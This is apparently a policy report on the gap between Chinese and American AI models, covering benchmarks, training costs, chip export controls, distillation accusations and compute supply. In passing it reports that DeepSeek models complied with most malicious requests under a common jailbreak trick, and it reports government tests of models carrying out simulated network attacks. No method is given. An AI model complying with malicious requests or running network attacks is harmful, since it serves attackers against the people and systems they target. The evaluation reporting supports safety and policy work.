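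In the other kind of test, a model has to attack a simulated network from beginning to end without help. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. The institute treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

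This is the best evidence that the gap has narrowed, because one tester used the same 70 tasks for both periods. But it covers only hacking, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The comparison also leaves out the latest American models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. A Chinese model that matches the American frontier of February has not demonstrated that it can make a similar jump, and the backward-looking gap does not measure whether it can.

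### How 3 percent and eight months can both be true

Bloomberg Intelligence bases its latest estimate of the gap on LiveBench, a public benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. Its analyst Robert Lea wrote on 5 October 2026 that Chinese models' lag behind American ones had fallen from 15 percent early in the year to about 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or just under 3 percent of the higher score. The gap is 14 percent if it is measured by points short of a perfect score, since DeepSeek's model fell short by 18.9 points and Anthropic's by 16.6. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

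Stanford University's annual AI Index also reports the gap as a small percentage. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 percent. The ratings come from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The difference here is about 40 points, which on the usual scale means people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the models would be the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. The percentage is therefore meaningless, and so is DeepSeek V4's 37 percent deficit against GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, which has the same property.

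Stanford's figures show that the American lead on Arena grew in the year after February 2025, when the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 percent.

LiveBench scores have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling, and scores near a ceiling bunch together. Suppose one model has ten times another's odds of solving any given task. On a test where the weaker model solves half the tasks, the stronger one solves 91 percent, a difference of 41 points. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 95 percent, the stronger one solves 99.5 percent, a difference of only 4.5 points, even though the models are just as far apart. In CAISI's July results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent on one of the mathematics tests, ahead of Mythos Preview at 95 percent, but on PortBench it scored 42 percent to Mythos Preview's 80.

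Small differences between the leading models can also depend on how a test is given. Z.ai supplied instructions for the mathematics tests that told a model how to lay out its answer, and CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. Changing the wording of a question can therefore shift a score by more than the whole gap Bloomberg Intelligence reported.

Developers can also prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's next model, says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. It calls this standard practice across the industry, so American scores benefit too. But a company that trails on more benchmarks has more of them to buy data for, which should shrink the gap in public scores faster than the gap in general ability. The commentary accepts GLM-5.3's scores as real but still expects the model to be narrower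 than its leading American rivals. A private test such as PortBench is harder to prepare for, which is probably one reason the Chinese models do so much worse on it.

### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and estimates of the gap differed more widely for it than for any earlier model. NDTV reported that it topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours, a first for a Chinese model. It came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind American models released one week and five weeks earlier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

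scaling01 ran the same calculation on two different indexes. Epoch had not yet scored Kimi K3, so he or she estimated its position, at 155.5, from the first test results.

| Measure | Kimi K3's gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch index (estimated), nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch index (estimated), trend lines | 6.1 |
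| Epoch index, forward-looking, at Moonshot's own pace | 8.6 |
| Epoch index, forward-looking, at the pace of Chinese models overall | 11 |

The forward-looking rows estimate how long after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese model will match it. These estimates are much longer than the backward-looking ones because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of earlier models. They are also much less certain. The range for the last row is 8.7 to 14.4 months, and Mythos Preview's score was converted from Anthropic's private version of the index. Projections from the two indexes differ too. If present trends hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's.

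scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more, because 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index comes from short coding problems and from tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using software tools to get a job done. Those happen to be Kimi K3's strengths. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, none tested hacking and none was a serious test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

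The official tests of Kimi K3 covered only hacking and did not measure the gap in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest American models but above GLM-5.2. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times. In a test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control of the program in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

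The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." When the frontier moves faster, each month of lag means a larger difference in ability, so the gap in ability can stay the same or grow even as the gap in months shrinks.

In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) listed the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, a gap of 18 points. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded a model that had scored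 60 in August, so much of the drop must come from the new method. These scores don't show how much ground Chinese developers lost, if any.

The same article cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. Its own figure of up to nine months is a projection of how wide the gap could become if Chinese developers lose access to American chips and to the outputs of American models.

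Epoch's and CAISI's estimates draw on the widest range of tests, and for 2026 they mostly fall between four and eight months. The much shorter estimates come from indexes that rely heavily on coding or on people's votes, and the very small percentages come from scales that make any gap look small. It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. In hacking, it seems to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, according to British figures. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages also fell steadily through 2026, though a percentage on a test with a maximum score is a poor guide to the gap in months. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to about six between May and July, while Epoch's rose from an average of four for open-weight models to six or seven for GLM-5.3. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, written in December, still starts from Epoch's estimate of seven months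 and adds about two for models that American companies have built but not released.

These measurements have not settled the argument in Washington. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have kept showing Chinese models months behind, yet people still say that China is catching up or winning. She attributes this to anxiety and a suspicion that benchmarks miss something. An American president who made an offer as the leader in AI today would have a lead of perhaps half a year, and Chinese negotiators could point to a leaderboard that a Chinese model had recently topped.

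## What did DeepSeek and later Chinese releases show?

On 20 January 2025 a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first of these reasoning models, o1, only four months earlier. According to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025), R1 reasoned about as well as o1. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use them.

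Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day after the release, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It was the largest one-day loss by any company on the American stock market. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. People were alarmed partly because DeepSeek seemed to have spent less than $6 million on training, while American companies were spending tens of millions.

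### Where the $6 million came from

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. The company added up the hours its chips had spent on the final training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. (Tokens, in the table, are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
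|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million total excluded its earlier research and trial experiments. The total also excluded the later training that made V3 into a reasoning model. So people were comparing the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies.

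A fairer comparison still favours DeepSeek. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better than V3 and took 30.84 million hours on a superior Nvidia chip, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, eleven times the cost of V3. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its hours, but *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a reason to believe its figure. Standard formulas for predicting training compute from a model's size and amount of data give about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3. DeepSeek trained efficiently but still needed roughly the computing that the formulas predict.

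### From R1 to V4

In September 2025 the American government published a much less flattering assessment of DeepSeek in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested R1, an update to R1 and the newer V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less to use than V3.1 for similar performance, though this neither confirms nor refutes DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training a model.

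DeepSeek's security results were worse. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, its most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". But a model can be easy to misuse without being far behind in ability, and CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

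DeepSeek itself agreed that it was behind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the model it previewed on 24 April 2026, states that V4's reasoning fell marginally short of the best American models. DeepSeek concluded from this that V4 trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". In the company's internal tests of V4 as an agent, it beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, both from the previous autumn. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* points out that admitting a lag is unusual in a product launch. DeepSeek has an incentive to understate its lag, so its estimate is probably too low. CAISI's estimate was eight months.

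V4 caused no panic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judged that V4 was probably the best open model available but was not evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

### The summer of 2026

In June Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, which topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that Kimi's arrival "highlights that Zhipu’s success was not a one-off", according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). R1 had shown that one Chinese company could get close to the frontier, and eighteen months later several could.

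Washington was surprised again. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that some experts in 2022 had put the American lead at three years or more, but that it had now "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told him, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times.

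A fall of six places doesn't show how far Kimi K3 was behind, because a ranking counts only how many models are ahead. A model can drop quickly when four American companies release models within a few weeks. Kimi K3's lag on the same index was 1.2 to 1.6 months in July, by scaling01's figures, and a little over three months by mid-September, because two more months had passed. An American official quoting the September ranking and a Chinese official quoting July's could give different impressions of the same model.

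Kimi K3's other attraction was its price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, cost $48.99, Kimi K3 cost $11.91, and OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $4.35. Kimi K3 was therefore cheaper than Fable 5, but not cheaper than American models in general. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test is weak evidence of which model is ahead.

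DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and claimed in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the model matched closed frontier models on the "vast majority of benchmarks" and could complete over 95 percent of real-world tasks. The second claim is hard to check because there is no complete list of such tasks. The company also conceded a gap on scientific work that requires expert knowledge, and a "distinct overall performance gap" with the largest closed models on tasks involving images. After this release, Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at 3 percent.

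### Did export controls fail?

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. When DeepSeek released R1 anyway, many people concluded that the restrictions had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* supports the more modest conclusion that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier. That conclusion is hard to dispute after the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

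But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, thought the controls were hurting the company. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in 2024, before R1 came out, blaming "bans on shipments of advanced chips" instead. He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but executives rarely volunteer that their company lacks something its competitors have, and his complaint has held up. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips, after Washington tightened the rules on renting them in other Asian countries.

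Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but were unlikely to halt it. He also thought they had pushed China to build its own chip industry sooner. He attributed the small gap partly to efficient engineering, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. If smuggling and rental explain part of China's success, that success shows that the controls leaked, not that chips don't matter. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips. R1 was evidence of what skilled engineers could do with a limited number of American chips, but it is still unknown what they could do without that limit.

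The controls may well be one reason the US still leads by several months, though they clearly did not preserve a three-year lead.

### Do methods spread too fast for any lead to last?

R1 can also be read as evidence that it hardly matters who invents something, because everyone else will have it soon. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how this happens. Researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct other companies' methods from public information. One laboratory's success may also convince others that something is possible and worth the effort, a "four minute mile" effect. Franck and colleagues worried in 1945 that revealing the bomb would do the same. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and R1 followed o1 after four months.

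The spread of methods explains how China keeps up, but it does not give China a way to take the lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. A company a few months behind can copy techniques that others have already paid to test, and buy training data after the price has fallen. It loses these savings once it has nobody ahead to copy. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model has led at any point since 2023.

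That record doesn't rule out a Chinese company taking the lead, and Chinese researchers do more than copy. Chan points to innovations such as a DeepSeek method for processing long texts efficiently, which Z.ai has since adopted. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them too. To overtake those companies, a Chinese company would probably need a large advance that it kept secret, or much more computing power.

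The United States has therefore held a series of short leads. Chinese developers have matched each American model within months, but by then the United States has had a better one.

### Does China depend on American models to catch up?

The most contentious explanation of Chinese progress is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Just Security reports. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"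 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of taking capabilities from Fable, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further. They named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the details of the charges:

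| Company | Alleged activity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT since mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted records of models' reasoning and data for further training |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
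| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies said the companies had disguised their requests by spreading them across many accounts and resellers. They also objected to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure because it excluded the cost of data taken from American models. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government had ordered them.

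China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called distillation "a common practice" that American companies also use, accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards" and threatened countermeasures, according to the Associated Press (2026). Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, credited Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance". Neither ministry answered the specific charges. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that the commerce ministry, in an earlier statement about Kimi K3, both denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that everybody distils.

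The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. DeepSeek trained V4 by making separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one. But the American complaint is about using fake accounts and breaching the sellers' terms. A company can distil its own models without doing either.

Showing that distillation happened would not show that it is the core of Chinese progress, and some of the dates don't fit the claims about its role. CyberScoop lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model, but Grok 4 came out nearly six months after R1. Fable 5 had been available for only about five weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so Fable 5's outputs could have influenced little more than the last stage of training.

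The quantities are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens from American models would be about 0.02 percent of that. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that a small amount of excellent data can greatly improve a model in one area. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the article, still thinks the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues most strongly against the agencies. It accepts that American outputs help a model start learning to reason, but says they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

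The best attempt to quantify the effect of distillation comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported by ChinaTalk. The institute would expect the American advantage in computing alone to produce a lead of about 13 months, and it estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that testers observe. This match may support the estimate, but it may also be too close, since it leaves no room for Chinese companies to have gained anything from better algorithms or espionage. The institute also had to rely on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments in distilling R1.

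A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If distillation is as important as the agencies claim, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. But the US government tightened the chip rules at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

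### Which premises are at stake

The argument over export controls bears on Stimson's fourth premise, that the leader can give or withhold what it has. Truman could not slow Soviet physicists, whereas Washington can withhold enough chips to slow Chinese companies, though it has not been able to stop them.

The third premise, that the lead lasts long enough to negotiate, depends partly on how quickly methods spread. The talks of 1945 and 1946 took about fifteen months. If talks on AI took that long, China would probably match the model that led the world at the start before they ended. The United States would therefore have to base its offer on the expectation that American companies would produce the next leading model first, rather than on any one model.

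Distillation also bears on the fourth premise. If Chinese companies owe half a year of progress to American models, access to those models is valuable, and the United States could offer it or take it away. But American companies sell that access worldwide, and keeping it from Chinese companies alone has proved difficult. The dispute over distillation also affects the second premise, that both sides know who is ahead. DeepSeek admits in print that it trails by months, while the Chinese government attributes the country's progress to self-reliance. Chinese negotiators could accept that the United States is ahead and still deny that China needs anything from it.

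## Does the United States hold a lead that model scores miss?

A benchmark score measures one copy of a model that someone outside the company could test. It doesn't measure how many copies a country can run, what its companies have built but not released, or how fast they can build the next model. In these respects, the United States may be much further ahead than the four to eight months that testers usually find between released models.

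### Chips and data centres

Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that does half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, counts as half an H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

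Counting chips by owner gives China a smaller share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google held about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to about 8 percent, which closes most of the gap with the customs estimate. The US government may not have much better numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the government has a credible secret estimate.

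China is even further behind in new chips. Epoch AI compared the expected output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia's:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the most favourable end of Epoch's range. Other Chinese companies also make chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times estimate that China's whole supply for the year is up to 3.5 million chips, against demand for well over 5 million. If those chips performed as well on average as Huawei's, they would amount to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone,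 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Huawei's main problem now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American rules also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories fit about half as many transistors into the same space. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

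The shortage shows in China's data centres and in the prices paid there for chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A rack of Nvidia chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, found that the Chinese military was still seeking Nvidia chips because Chinese ones did not meet its needs, according to 吳賜山's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026).

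American companies are also spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese companies. Private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times larger in the United States than in China, but that comparison excludes the government funds that do much of China's investing.

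The large American advantage in compute has produced only a small lead in models. The Institute for Progress based its estimate of a 13-month lead before distillation on an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. To gain three more months, the United States would have to go from 16 times China's compute to 32 times.

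However, a country with seven times as many chips can also run roughly seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model, for work such as writing software, searching for security flaws or doing research. A benchmark that tests one copy won't show this difference.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals supply about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The second share is larger because the rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

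On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict this supply. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid this limit by splitting the work between linked data centres or selling through an intermediary. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to Chinese clients.

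Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever the final customer is. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting as warm and the chip restrictions as a new source of friction. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to computing power "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

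According to ChinaTalk, the rule could add six months to the American lead in compute. If Chinese companies lost every rented chip, they would lose a third of their compute for frontier training and would have to increase what remained 1.5-fold to recover. Worldwide sales of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace a 1.5-fold increase takes a little over five months. China might need longer, since it is short of chips. But if each doubling of compute advances models by about three months, losing a third of its compute would set Chinese models back by only about two months.

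The rule may also be weaker than it looks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. The Bureau had also supported a bill in Congress that would have extended its powers to remote access, which could help anyone who challenges the rule in court. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for it.

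Washington could also give up much of its advantage by allowing more chip sales to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted the full hacking features of its GPT-6 Astra. But measurements can still include restricted models. British and American government testers, for example, both examined Mythos Preview.

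Outsiders cannot measure a model that a company has shown to no one. The true gap is the gap between released models, plus the progress that American companies are holding back, minus the progress that Chinese companies are holding back. In December, ChinaTalk added two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate to account for unreleased American models. That makes the gap nine months if Chinese companies release models as soon as they finish them, seven if they hold back two months of progress, and five if they hold back four. Chinese companies that attract users by publishing weights probably have less reason to wait, but this is a guess about their motives, and it does not cover any systems that the Chinese government may have.

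A secret lead is of limited use for making a leader's offer. Stimson did not have to convince Moscow that the bomb worked, because everyone knew about Hiroshima. A president relying on an unreleased model would have to show it to Chinese officials or ask them to trust his description of it. A demonstration could also help China catch up by proving that such a model was possible, an effect Franck and colleagues had feared with the bomb.

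### What a lead of seven months is worth

Researchers often measure a model's ability by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every $d$ months, a lead of $L$ months makes it longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
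| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |

Suppose the best American model succeeds at eight-hour tasks half the time, and the best Chinese model is seven months behind. If the length of task that models can complete with that success rate doubles every seven months, the Chinese model can manage four-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the Chinese model can manage tasks of a little under two and a half hours.

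The same arithmetic quantifies thezvi's remark about denser months. If the doubling time and the lead both fall from seven months to four, the American model can still do tasks twice as long as the Chinese model can. Some of the narrowing that British testers found in hacking between 2025 and 2026 may also reflect a shorter doubling time.

A factor of two or three matters most when the stronger model can do an important task that the weaker one usually can't. In The Last Ones, the British network-attack test, the two strongest American models finished more often than not, while Kimi K3 finished only once. An attacker would care much more about that difference than about a few points on a general index. But Kimi K3 did finish once, whereas the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in 1945.

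### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI models can do AI research, the country with the best models may improve them faster and pull further ahead. American laboratories report that their models already do part of this work, but the figures come from the companies themselves. The share of work that models do is also not the same as the increase in research speed. If models did a quarter of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other three quarters, and research would go at most a third faster.

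Research can keep accelerating only if each improvement in the models speeds up the work enough to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and co-authors found in September 2026 that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

Even a one-time increase in the speed of research could widen the gap in ability. Suppose American research becomes a third faster today, and Chinese research gets the same boost in seven months, when China's models reach today's American level. China then stays seven months behind. But American companies now make as much progress in seven months as they used to make in more than nine, so the gap in ability grows by a third.

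The gap in months would widen only if Chinese companies got less help than American ones from equally good models. China's shortage of chips could cause this, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. If China got no increase in speed, the United States would gain an extra four months of progress every year, measured at the old pace. Distillation and published research would let China recover some of that progress. The American advantage in compute could therefore become much more valuable if AI research becomes largely automated, which is the best reason to think that the present gap understates the American position.

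### Where China is stronger

Chan told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence mattered, but he does not think they are all that matters. He says Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly treats the rivalry as a broader contest between two economic systems, in which China has many AI engineers, cheap models and control over some critical parts of the supply chain.

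The American advantage in chips is also smaller for running models than for training them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, but the two may move equal amounts of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can write an answer. The estimate assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's chip, which has no official price. Huawei also cannot yet make many of these chips.

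Heffernan considers China particularly strong in building power supplies for data centres. Cheap, plentiful electricity helps a country that has to use less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Electricity could matter more after 2030. A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that by then China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines while American companies are running short of power, and that China could overtake the United States in both compute and models. That would require a breakthrough China has not yet made.

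China also has an advantage in manufacturing. Chan reports that Unitree, a Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and American companies may struggle to match China's supply chains. Robots still need better software, though. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's AI Index, they succeeded at only 12 percent of tasks in real households and 89 percent in simulations. The November rule also does little to slow adoption. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Chinese education company, told AFP that few companies building AI into their products train their own models (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

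Chinese AI has been surprisingly successful inside the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. Airbnb's customer service system, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The committee blamed this adoption on the lack of an American open-weight model that was as good for the price.

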